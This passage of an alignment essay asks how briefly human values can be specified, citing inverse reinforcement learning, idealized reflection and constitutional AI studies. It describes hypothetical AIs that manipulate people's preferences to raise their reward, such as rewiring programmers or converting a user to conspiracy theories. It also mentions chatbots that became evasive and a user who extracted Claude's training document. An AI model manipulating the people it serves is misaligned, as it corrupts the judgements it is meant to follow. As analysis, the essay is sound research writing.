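Charity is a normative assumption, and too much of it gives the wrong answer for the cake eater. The most charitable reading of their behaviour is that they make no mistakes, so they must like cake and enjoy saying otherwise. Ku's proposal avoids this by appealing to the standards people use to decide what to value. To the objection that one person's bias may be another's taste, Ku answered that a distortion is a change in values that does not come from satisfying those standards. Eating the cake is therefore a mistake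 if the eater's own standards reject it. The designers don't have to list people's biases, but they must define charity, matching structure and higher-order standards precisely enough for a machine to use, and those definitions add to the pointer's length.

### Counting competence as evidence

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes to infer what people want from what they are good at getting. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) includes this idea in a hypothesized protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, formerly PreDCA. To test a utility function U, take the share of all possible policies that would achieve at least as much U as the person's own policy, giving simpler policies more weight. Then:

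g(U) = −log2(share)

score(U) = g(U) − K(U)

If one policy in a million does as well as the person, g is about 20 bits. Each extra point of score doubles the probability that U is what the person wants.

This handles the degenerate pairs well. The reward R_π rewards only what the person does. Only π earns as much of this reward as the person does, and its weight is about 2^−K(π), so g is about K(π). But R_π also takes about K(π) bits to describe, so its score is close to zero. With zero reward, every policy does equally well, so the score is again about zero. The reward −R_π scores far lower, because the person gets as little of it as possible and it still takes about K(π) bits to describe. The negation of a goal that the person pursues well gets a negative score for the same reason.

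The scores depend on how policies are weighted. If all sequences of n yes-or-no choices counted equally, only one in 2^n would match the person exactly, so R_π would score n − K(π) and would beat more sensible candidates once the person had made enough choices. Weighting by length alone is also inadequate, because a short program could find the best policy for U by brute force. Its length would be only K(U) plus a constant, so no score could exceed that constant. Kosoy's fuller definition therefore also penalizes policies for the computing time and memory they use. A later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that some very goal-directed programs might still get low scores, because explicit optimization algorithms are short.

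*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines another formal measure of how goal-directed a system is with respect to a given utility function, and provides algorithms for computing it.

Kosoy's normative assumption is that people are fairly competent at getting what they want. If the cake eater exercises, reads labels and keeps medical appointments, valuing health explains a lot of behaviour that few simple policies would match, and eating one slice a day lowers that explanation's score only a little. If they do none of those things, a taste for cake is probably the better explanation, whatever they say they value.

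The assumption can also select a crude version of the right goal. One critic compared happiness defined by certain chemical states in the brain with happiness as people would understand it if they were wiser. Ordinary behaviour promotes both about equally well, so g is similar for the two. The chemical definition is shorter, and a difference of 100 bits would make it 2^100 times more probable. An AI that maximized happiness in this chemical sense might put everyone's brain in a vat.

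### Assuming a model of the mistakes

Most practical work assumes a planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences from choices, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both generally assume that people maximize expected reward, with some randomness. This assumption can be useful. One system in the survey, trained on 110 million Google Maps trips, learned how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

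Some ambiguity remains even when the assumed planner is exactly right. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, one can choose any function Φ of the situation and add this to the reward, where β is the discount factor and s′ is the next situation:

Φ(s) − β × (expected value of Φ(s′))

Over a whole sequence of actions the additions cancel, except for the value of Φ at the start, which no action can change. The best plan stays the same, so no amount of behavioural data can reveal which Φ is present. Not knowing Φ is harmless in the original environment, but it can matter in a new one, where actions lead to different situations and the additions no longer cancel.

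A model that allows for bias can explain the cake eater's behaviour better. Suppose the eater divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. Eating the cake is worth 10 at the time, and the harm to their health is 15 a day later. When the cake is in front of them, they compare 10 with 15/2 = 7.5 and eat it. A week earlier, they compare 10/8 = 1.25 with 15/9 ≈ 1.67 and resolve not to. The same reward function explains both eating the cake and resolving not to, without assuming a special pleasure in making resolutions.

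*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies agents whose discounting can have this form. It shows that two reward functions are indistinguishable exactly when one can be turned into the other by a transformation that leaves the model's predicted behaviour unchanged. This result assumes that the model has already been chosen. Someone still has to decide whether the discounting is a flaw in the planner or part of what the person wants. That decision determines whether an AI should follow the preference the person has a week ahead or the one they have at the table.

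A slightly wrong model can also give very wrong answers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far a real policy can depart from each standard model before the inferences fail. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, cite a result that, in tasks with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

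Weaker assumptions avoid some of these errors, but they let an observer infer less about the agent's values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning and assumes only that its average shortfall from the best policy eventually vanishes. In general, an observer can then infer only which action the agent prefers in each situation, not how it ranks the others. Assuming that the agent chooses better actions with predictably higher probability gives a bound on the error in the whole inferred reward function. But to fit this assumption perfectly, an agent must know the exact value of every action, which people don't.

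Researchers can estimate preferences and mistakes together if the list of possible mistakes is short. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for choices in a repeated game. A player who contributes little may not care about others, may not plan far ahead, or may discount future benefits. The paper's model has parameters for each of these, for occasional lapses, and for a tendency to repeat earlier choices. Any systematic error missing from the list can bias the estimated preferences.

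Schwarzer and colleagues accept Mindermann and Armstrong's result and get the missing information from labelled examples. They train a system on behaviour paired with the reward function behind it, so that it learns to infer the reward function from the behaviour without an explicit theory of mistakes. With enough data, the method does as well as any could, provided new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. In simulated robotics tasks, it inferred goals even from very poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

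The labels are easy to get when an experimenter sets the goal, such as moving a block to a certain spot. To learn people's values in general, the system would need examples of whole lives labelled with what those people really valued. For the cake eater, whoever wrote the label would first have to decide whether eating the cake was a mistake.

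## What "would conclude after reflection" adds

The phrase "what these humans would conclude after reflection" seems to make that decision unnecessary. It refers to a verdict, and a person's policy already includes every verdict they would give in every situation. Let s be a description of the conditions of reflection, such as a quiet room, a library and a year to think. To score a possible future, a program can look up the score the person would give it after s. This takes no planner and no reward function, so:

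K(V | π) ≤ K(s) + a constant

Mindermann and Armstrong's conjecture that K(p, R | π) is large could then be true without making the pointer long. All six accounts of the cake eater predict the same answer after a year in the quiet room, so an AI that needs only the answer doesn't have to choose between them.

This works because whatever the person would say after s counts as their values by definition. But the policy also includes what they would say after a week without sleep, under hypnosis, or with a skilled flatterer, and these conditions are about as easy to describe as the quiet room. Designers who choose the quiet room make the normative assumption that flattery and exhaustion distort judgement and that books and solitude don't. The room can also influence the answer. If the cake eater discounts the future as in the earlier example, they may answer differently when there is cake in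 the room.

Specifying a reflection still takes a shorter description than dividing a whole policy into wants and mistakes. Designers need only one set of conditions that they trust, rather than a way to judge every situation. They can exclude hypnosis from those conditions without having a theory of it.

Designers can't exclude every doubtful influence from the reflection, because without books, company or arguments it would hardly change anyone's mind. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist who learns that the novel would convert them too may well call that brainwashing, but after reading it they would call it an insight. Designers have to decide whether to allow the novel in the reflection.

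A short rule might settle such cases. For example, designers could exclude any influence that would work regardless of its content, such as that of an orator who can convince anyone of anything. Carlsmith points out that people also become attached to whichever home town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The rule also allows the novel's influence, which works because of its content.

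### Forty bits

Suppose the designers face twenty independent choices about the procedure, with four options each. Four of the choices might be:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Whose reflection | The designers, the AI's users, everyone alive, or future people as well |
| How long | A week, a year, a thousand years, or until their views stop changing |
| With what information | A library, a library and tutors, everything the AI knows, or all of that and simulated experiences |
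| How to combine disagreements | Majority vote, average scores, bargaining, or acting only where nearly everyone agrees |

Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so all twenty choices take 40 bits, less than the roughly 50 bits needed to encode the phrase itself. Yet those 40 bits can distinguish 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, procedures.

If two of the four options are acceptable for each of the twenty choices, about a million of the procedures are acceptable, and a designer who picked at random would have about a one in a million chance of getting one. A careful designer would do better, but the chance of making at least one error grows with each choice. With a 90% chance of picking an acceptable option each time, the chance of getting all twenty right is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With a 99% chance each time, it is about 82%.

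An instruction can be short without the designers knowing that it is right. For example, any six-digit number has a description length of about 20 bits, whether or not it opens a particular safe. Similarly, if K(V|W, D) is small, then some short instruction to the interpreter W picks out the right values, but the designers can't tell from this which instruction it is.

We can't test a procedure for reflection as clearly as we can test a combination by trying it on a lock, because every procedure yields a conclusion and the people who reach it will usually think they reasoned well.

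The AI can supply some of the missing bits from what it knows about the world, such as how long people can concentrate before they start making mistakes in arithmetic. Other bits are harder to get this way. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, contrasts an AI that has trouble with general relativity with an AI that wants paperclips. As they improve themselves, we can expect the first to correct its physics, but the second won't correct its goal, because it uses that goal to decide which changes are improvements. The same is probably true of the rule for combining disagreements. An AI built to follow the majority won't discover from further observation that it should have looked for near-unanimity.

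### Whether the procedures disagree

The designers don't need to know which procedure is right if every procedure leads to the same conclusion. If the trillion procedures led to only eight conclusions, three correct bits would be enough to select one of those conclusions.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect different answers. In one, he compares people with a robot that has "maximize paperclips" written in a particular slot in its program. An engineer could make the robot far more intelligent and check that the slot still contains the same goal. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, desires and habits. A procedure that turns these into coherent values therefore has no goal to preserve that anyone could check separately.

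Two copies of a person could also end up caring about different things if they read the same books and had the same experiences in a different order. Giving both copies all the facts might not make them agree. If someone can't decide how to weigh loyalty against fairness based on what they know now, learning everything else may not settle it.

Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, which are probably not conscious and whose appeal it can only compare to that of abstract jazz. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies. He knows that he would choose the patterns if he went through the procedure that produced this being, but he still can't tell whether the being has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

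How people practise ethics gives some support to these worries. In *Our values are underdefined changeable and manipulable*, Armstrong suggests that even professional philosophers, whose positions are more consistent than most people's, often hold them for contingent and random reasons.

The fact that people agree now is weak evidence that they would agree after reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to walking. People who start at the same spot and walk ten metres stay close together whatever their directions, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction puts them far apart. People now agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so cared only about the balance of pleasure over suffering, would still have to agree on which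 physical systems produce pleasure most efficiently and which experiences are best. The essay argues that the idealizing procedure also has "free parameters", such as how much weight to give intuitions against simplicity, and how far from their present views people are willing to go.

None of this measures how much the conclusions would differ. Forethought also sets a strict standard, since it asks whether people would agree so closely that none of them would see most of the possible value lost. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his idealized selves would want to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as possible, and that most of them might still deserve deference. He argues against the theory that idealization determines what is valuable, and sets aside the easier problem of finding a process that is better than the alternatives. His arguments are therefore strong against the claim that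 the phrase picks out one exact V, but weaker against designers who would accept any of a large set of good outcomes.

### Leaving the choices to reflection

In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano delegates the open questions to an idealized process of reflection. He defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after that process. An AI would also need to know how its actions affect which world comes about, and philosophers disagree about how to define that. Christiano avoids the question by defining the value of an action directly, as how good he would judge it to be after reflection. Until the AI knows what he would conclude, it acts on its best estimate. He admits that this "feels like a bit of a cheat", but thinks the feeling is an illusion.

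Designers could treat the twenty choices in the same way. They would make, say, five to set up a modest first procedure and leave the other fifteen to the people in it. The designers would then need to get only 10 bits right.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano says that deferring to human judgement looks significantly more promising than working out the right settings in advance, because an AI that defers to people about values already needs most of the same techniques. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he makes the related suggestion of taking small steps, each of which ratifies the next. The first might only remove the risk of extinction and some destructive conflicts, so that people could choose the next step safely. But he thinks even the simplest step is value-laden, since different ways of idealizing a person could balance their conflicting desires differently.

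Some choices have to come before the first step. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three for any AI that follows the combined views of a group:

- Standing: whose views count.
- Measurement: how the AI finds out what those views are.
- Aggregation: how it combines them.

The group can reconsider all three choices later, but only through a process that already has an answer to each. Baum calls this the problem of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". Women in the United States and other countries first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. If the first round excluded children under fifteen, it would leave out about a quarter of the people now alive, and the adults would decide whether to include them later. If each choice has four options, the designers must specify 6 bits themselves.

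Christiano's own formal version of delegation, in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, also holds several things fixed. A person receives a question and has a few days to write an answer. They may consult an oracle, J, which immediately answers any other question they put to it. Write R(J) for the rule that matches each question with the answer the person would write with J's help. J represents the person's considered judgement if:

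J = R(J)

The oracle J already gives the answers that the person would reach by using it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if its answers can be partly random. This definition delegates a great deal, because the person can ask J which method to use, which information to trust and what could go wrong. It still fixes the person, their surroundings and the number of days.

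The choice of person matters because delegation requires some skill. Christiano notes that a four-year-old with such an oracle would probably judge questions of political economy no better than before. He thinks there is a good chance adults are different, because they know to ask how they should approach a question.

The equation can also have more than one solution. Suppose the person evaluates a chess position by asking J about the positions that could follow, and play can return to the same position. J's answer may then depend on itself, so that "White wins" and "Black wins" both satisfy the equation. In Christiano's extreme case, anyone who reads a certain answer repeats it, whatever question they are considering. He thinks this is unlikely, and that people could check their reasoning carefully enough to remove errors faster than they introduce them.

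Carlsmith objects to judging a procedure by whether the person it produces approves of it. Someone who could brainwash him into wanting only paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as an improvement. Christiano's small steps are a better test, since the person approves each change before it happens. But a long series of changes, each acceptable to the person who makes it, could still lead to an outcome the original person would have rejected. If different starting procedures don't converge, delegation leaves the designers with fewer bits to get right, but those bits may affect everything that follows.

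### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* describes an ambiguity that more careful reflection would not remove. He imagines two calculators on which someone presses 2, + and 3. The first computes 2 + 3, while the second computes whatever it outputs when someone presses those keys. If a faulty circuit makes the first display 6, its answer is wrong, but the second is correct by definition whatever number it displays.

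"What these humans would conclude" could be read in two ways. People may be trying to answer a definite question, in which case what they would conclude is good but fallible evidence of the answer. Or the answer may simply be whatever they would conclude. The phrase is the same length on both readings.

Yudkowsky says moral reasoning is like the adding calculator. He rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's summary of his view, which was that "I should X" means "I would attempt to X were I fully informed". He thinks someone who asks what they should do is asking how to save their people, how everyone can have more fun, and around a thousand other things. The full question is too complicated for the person to write out, so an AI would have to discover it by examining the person. *Humans Reflecting on HRH* also treats conclusions as fallible, warning that even the best reflection people could achieve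 might not converge to human values.

If conclusions can be wrong, the phrase loses the advantage it seemed to have over inferring preferences. A faulty adding calculator behaves exactly like a working calculator that computes something else, so an observer has to know which question it was built to answer before calling its output a mistake. To call a person's conclusion a mistake, the AI again has to divide the person into a planner and a reward. It can avoid this only if conclusions are correct by definition, and then it has to accept whatever the flatterer talks people into.

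### Conclusions that an AI can change

The self-referring reading has a further problem if the AI can affect the people it refers to. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers tell an AI to do what they want, and it scores each outcome by how much of a thing exists and how strongly they want it. Twenty units of something they want weakly are worth 20 points. But the AI could alter the programmers to want iron atoms strongly, making 30 units of iron worth 60. Forbidding the AI to change the programmers would also prevent it from talking to them, since talking to people changes them.

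Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem mathematically by letting a person's reward function change over time. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first showing scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, converting him is the best plan whenever it looks at least three steps ahead.

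An AI that always uses Bob's initial reward function would leave him alone. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies when the AI recorded his preferences, the AI would keep him believing in them, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. The formulas for the two objectives differ by a single subscript, which gives the time at which Bob evaluates the AI's action. That subscript adds almost nothing to the formula's length, but it determines whether the AI tries to change Bob or to stop him from changing.

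Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these two, and find that each can either reward unwanted influence or be so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. They classify coherent extrapolated volition as an objective that evaluates everything by one privileged reward function, and note that someone has to make a normative choice about which function to use.

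The word "would" in the seven-word phrase allows a partial solution. Designers can refer to what people, as they were on a certain date, would conclude in a hypothetical setting. Christiano's 2012 definition did this with brain scans. Nothing the AI does later can change who those people were. Specifying the date adds at most 59 bits, as it did in the coordinates for a brain.

Designers would also have to choose which date to use. Some people will be in Bob's position on any given day, and others may have put them there on purpose. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias an AI that follows them. If designers announced the date in advance, anyone who wanted to do this would know how long they had.

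A date also can't keep people completely fixed, because reflection is only useful if it changes them. Yudkowsky accepts that arguments can change a person's deepest values, and even what they count as a moral argument, as long as the changes develop from a particular starting point. The date specifies that starting point, but the designers still have to specify which changes develop from it and which replace it. The change in an altruist who has just read Carlsmith's novel could be either kind.

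## How short an instruction can steer a language model

Language models now act as interpreters for sentences about values, so researchers can measure how much a sentence of a given length changes a model's behaviour. Let W be a model pretrained to predict a very large body of text, and let B be some pattern of behaviour. If an instruction of 1,000 bits gets W to show B, then K(B|W) is at most about 1,000 bits. B is only a stand-in for V, the values the designers care about, but a short instruction with a large effect would suggest that W already has concepts close to the ones the instruction names.

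### One principle or many

The closest test of a very short pointer is from 2023, when Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether a model could learn ethical behaviour from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They worked at the AI company Anthropic and used constitutional AI, a method that trains a chatbot on a model's judgements in place of people's. The written principles behind those judgements make up the constitution. The method has five steps:

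1. A language model writes questions that invite a certain kind of bad answer, such as one expressing a wish for power.
2. A chatbot writes two answers to each question.
3. A pretrained model with 175 billion parameters reads the question, both answers and one principle, and estimates how likely each answer is to be the better one.
4. The researchers use these estimates to train a preference model, which gives a score to any answer.
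5. They train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, with the preference model's score as the reward.

The specific constitution had twenty principles, four for each of five traits: a stated desire for power, a stated desire for self-preservation, a stated desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. The general constitution had nine sentences, all variations on doing what is best for humanity, including one about which answer is "less existentially risky for the human race". They total just under 1,000 characters. That is about 8,000 bits as plain text, or 1,000 bits at the roughly one bit per character that good predictors achieve for English.

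Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, where each question had a harmless answer and a risky one. In the cleanest comparison, two models learned from the same questions and answers and differed only in whether their labels came from general or specific principles. On some sets, the model trained with general principles preferred the harmless answer almost as often as the other model. It did worst on questions about an AI's insistence on its own identity, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

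Another preference model learned from 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits, again with only the general principles. It beat a preference model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness at identifying the less harmful answer in 500 pairs where four crowdworkers had agreed which one that was.

These results depended on model size. Kundu and colleagues gave the same labels to preference models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters. The smaller models recognised ordinary harmfulness fairly well, but on the nine trait tests the general principles seemed to work only at 175 billion. So the effect of the same 1,000 bits varied greatly between models, even though the largest model had already applied the principles to produce the labels. The same nine sentences would probably work better with newer models, so the threshold is not a property of the principles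 themselves.

The chatbot results were more mixed. Crowdworkers rated one chatbot as helpful as a chatbot from ordinary constitutional AI and nearly as harmless. But its preference model had also learned from 97,706 human judgements of which answer was more helpful. At one bit each, those judgements are almost 100 times as long as the constitution, without counting the text of the answers. A second chatbot, trained without those judgements, became evasive after about 250 training steps. Training for both also started from a chatbot that had already learned from human feedback on helpfulness. The preference models are therefore better evidence that a pointer can be short, though even they needed more than the nine sentences, including 44 sample questions and some worked examples of the judging task.

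The chatbots also avoided expressing opinions, which none of the nine sentences mentions. Kundu and colleagues showed them statements of opinion, including one in favour of welcoming immigrants, and asked whether they would say such a thing. Across 133 sets of statements about personality, politics, religion and ethics, the chatbots answered "no" to nearly everything, whichever side a statement took. When they answered at length, they explained that an AI should leave such questions to people. Keeping quiet about its opinions may be the best thing an AI can do for humanity, but the designers did not write that down, so the behaviour must have come from the models or from some other part of training.

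Kundu and colleagues call this reliance on the model's own reading "a potentially huge problem". They expect the reading to vary with culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that the resulting bias could be hard to detect before release. Both works also note that the specific principles in longer constitutions give finer control over specific behaviour. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

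### Working back from choices to principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from a record of which of two texts people preferred to find the list of at most n principles that best enables a model to reproduce those choices. This treats human preferences as data to compress, so it comes close to measuring their description length directly.

In their method, a model looks at one choice at a time and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to all the choices, and the method keeps the principles that are right more often than wrong.

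The main test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of texts, each judged by four people. OpenAI's GPT-4o derived principles from 65 pairs and applied them to 65 others. The principles made almost no difference on the original choices, because GPT-4o already agreed with most people's choices without them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice and repeated the test. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with them. When they used 324 pairs to derive the principles and 324 to apply them, the figures were 34% and 61%. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

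This is good evidence that GPT-4o can follow written principles against its own habits. The result is less impressive as compression, because reversing every choice takes only one bit. A program that ran GPT-4o without any principles and then flipped its answer would agree with 66% of the reversed choices in the larger test, compared with 61% for the list.

Preferences unrelated to a model's habits make a fairer test. Findeis and colleagues made up thirty choices from three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The method often recovered principles close to these. They also derived three principles for each of two real users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each list made the model agree more often with the user it came from, but transferred poorly to the other user. However, the users had made only nine and twelve choices,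 and the researchers tested the lists on the same choices they had used to derive them.

A larger follow-up, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), tested lists of 30 principles on three sets of human choices with six language models. A model with a list reproduced 64.5% of new choices on average. Discarding weak principles early and rewriting borderline ones raised this to 65.5%.

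We can convert this into bits. Without any way to predict them, choices between two texts take one bit each to record. With a predictor that is right 65% of the time, we only need to record where it goes wrong, which takes

−0.65 log2(0.65) − 0.35 log2(0.35) ≈ 0.93 bits

per choice. The saving is about 0.07 bits. If the 30 principles took 2,000 bits to write down, the list would pay for itself only after about 30,000 choices, and some of the saving would be due to what the model knew without the list. A longer list could not recover everything that is missing, because people also disagree with one another and sometimes choose carelessly.

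Some of what the principles recover is hard to call a value. In Chatbot Arena, a principle that favours overly long answers agreed with 57% of the choices it applied to. In AlpacaEval, one that favours numbered lists agreed with 73%. Findeis and colleagues describe these as biases, which seems right. But, as with the cake eater, the choices alone do not show whether people like long answers or mistake length for quality.

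The lists also leave out how to combine the principles when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways to combine them. In one, a model reads the whole list and gives a verdict. In the other, the model judges the texts by each principle separately, and a program counts the votes. The methods gave the same verdict only 73% of the time, or 78% with the improved principles.

Different models interpret even a single principle differently. When two models both thought a principle applied to a pair of texts, they agreed about 73% of the time on which text it favoured. Some of that disagreement is inconsistency, since a single model asked repeatedly agreed with itself only about 81% of the time. The remaining eight points are a rough measure of how differently the models read the same words. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution and whatever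 executes it as one system. The same claim, applied to pointers, is the first premise of the interpreter reply.

They also prove that a rule's length can depend heavily on the language it is written in. "Count the votes" is three words in English. As a decision tree, which checks one principle at a time and branches on the result, the same rule for 29 principles needs at least 2^14, or 16,384, end points. A rule that follows the first applicable principle on a ranked list needs only 59 end points.

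Clifford and colleagues cite two other groups that find the principles differently. Movva and colleagues (2025) use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break data down into a small number of active features. Kingslin and colleagues (2026) use debates about the principles between simulated people.

### Instructions made of numbers

Designers can instruct a model with a sentence or by changing its parameters, which is called fine-tuning. The size of the smallest change that works is another upper bound on K(B|W).

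*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines, estimates how much information a model can absorb during fine-tuning. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives one reward at the end. The text the model writes determines a direction in which its parameters could change, and the reward determines only how far to move them and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one. So if the reward is just right or wrong, each attempt gives at most one bit of information about what the designers are rewarding, however long the attempt is.

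The article applies this to MATH, a collection of competition problems. Training on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each can supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, had 5.3 million attempts, which gives a limit of about two thirds of a megabyte. Thinking Machines therefore predicted that a small add-on could hold everything a model learns from such training, and its experiments supported this. In maths training with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, changing an add-on of 3 million parameters worked as well as changing all 8 billion of the model's own parameters.

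The same limit applies to ratings of chatbots. If users give a million answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down, this kind of training can provide at most a million bits about what they want. Anything else the chatbot gets right about their wishes must come from pretraining or other data.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small the add-on can be. They fixed a few random directions in which to change a model and trained only how far to move along each. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has nearly 8 billion parameters, they trained 13 numbers that take up 26 bytes. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. At 208 bits, this instruction is about half as long as the seven-word phrase in plain text.

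The experiment measures mathematical reasoning, not values. In a second set of results, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K with no training and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters, so much of the 15-point gain in the first test may come from its question format or its method of extracting answers. Still, the average over six maths tests in the second set rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training every parameter raised it to 55.2%.

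Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They also mention evidence that Qwen models saw similar problems during pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do equally well. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones, as one would expect if they already contained more of the information.

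The 13 numbers take up only 208 bits, but finding them took 90,000 attempts at problems with known answers. Questions about values have no known answers to check against, so designers could not recognise the right 208-bit change even if one existed. They could not recognise the right procedure for reflection either.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure prompts and parameter changes on the same scale. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task. The program can use the model, and the model's own length isn't counted. They write such programs in Python and count every bit of the script, including any examples or parameters, to get an upper bound on the task's complexity.

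Some of these programs are very short. Olmo3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits. No pretrained model in the study scored above 29.6% without help. Well over half of the program was the script that runs the model, so the part specific to maths took no more than about 1,500 bits. A program of 3,992 bits substantially improved Olmo3-7B's translation from English into French. Following detailed formatting instructions was harder, and the models needed about 10 million bits to do their best.

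Further training can move information from the instruction into the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on versions of the models already fine-tuned as assistants. These versions scored higher, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved their scores. Fine-tuning probably also explains why GPT-4o needed no principles to match the original AlpacaEval choices. Findeis and colleagues note that this training had probably taught it very similar preferences.

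### Claude's constitution

Anthropic currently gives its model Claude a long written instruction and trusts the model a great deal to interpret it. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude. It has 23,000 words on 84 pages, compared with 2,700 words in 2023, according to Computerworld's *Anthropic's Claude AI gets a new constitution embedding safety and ethics*. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to produce example text and to rank Claude's responses.

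The constitution's 23,000 words come to about 138,000 characters, at six characters a word including spaces. That is 1.1 million bits as plain text, or roughly 140,000 bits (under 18 kilobytes) at one bit per character. The constitution is about 140 times as long as the nine sentences about humanity. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4, a large model from 2023, at about a trillion parameters, or 3×10^13 bits. That is some 200 million times as long as the constitution. Parameters can hold less usable knowledge than their full size, perhaps two bits each according to a figure that Thinking Machines cites, but by that measure the model is still about 14 million times as long as the constitution.

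Some of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) gives rules that hardly depend on a reader's ethical views, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. Much of the rest relies on ordinary ethical words. One passage expresses the hope that the creators of powerful AI can help it "embody the best in humanity". Another, quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness*, states that Anthropic cares less about Claude's ethical theorizing than about Claude "knowing how to actually be ethical in a specific context".

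The word "ethical", like Yudkowsky's "Fnord", would mean nothing to a reader who had not already learned it. Claude has learned from an enormous amount of text how people use the word, so its designers can point to that usage without describing it.

The ordinary meaning of "ethical" is a reasonable target for an instruction because it distinguishes what is ethical from what most people currently approve of. People say things like "everyone thought it was ethical, and everyone was wrong", and a model that predicts such sentences well has to represent that difference. In this respect the word resembles Yudkowsky's adding calculator, whose answer can be mistaken. But people who use the word correctly still disagree about abortion, eating meat and what they owe to strangers, and its ordinary meaning doesn't settle who is right. The constitution can direct Claude to the shared concept, but either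 the designers or the model must answer the questions that concept leaves open.

The increase from 2,700 words to 23,000 could mean that shorter instructions had proved inadequate, but it could also have other causes. Computerworld describes a change from checklist-style rules towards explanations of why the principles matter, and explanations take more words. If a full account of human values took a million bits and the model contained none of them, as in the earlier illustration, an instruction of 140,000 bits could supply at most 14% of it.

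The document also shows how a pointer can become part of its interpreter. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values. The text was not in the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model at the start of each conversation. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that Claude had been trained on it, and the company later published the full document as the constitution. It is more than ten times as long as the published system prompt for the same model (Willison, 2026). Any test of how short a prompt can be and still get ethical behaviour from Claude now uses an interpreter already trained on those 140,000 bits.

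### Average scores and rare cases

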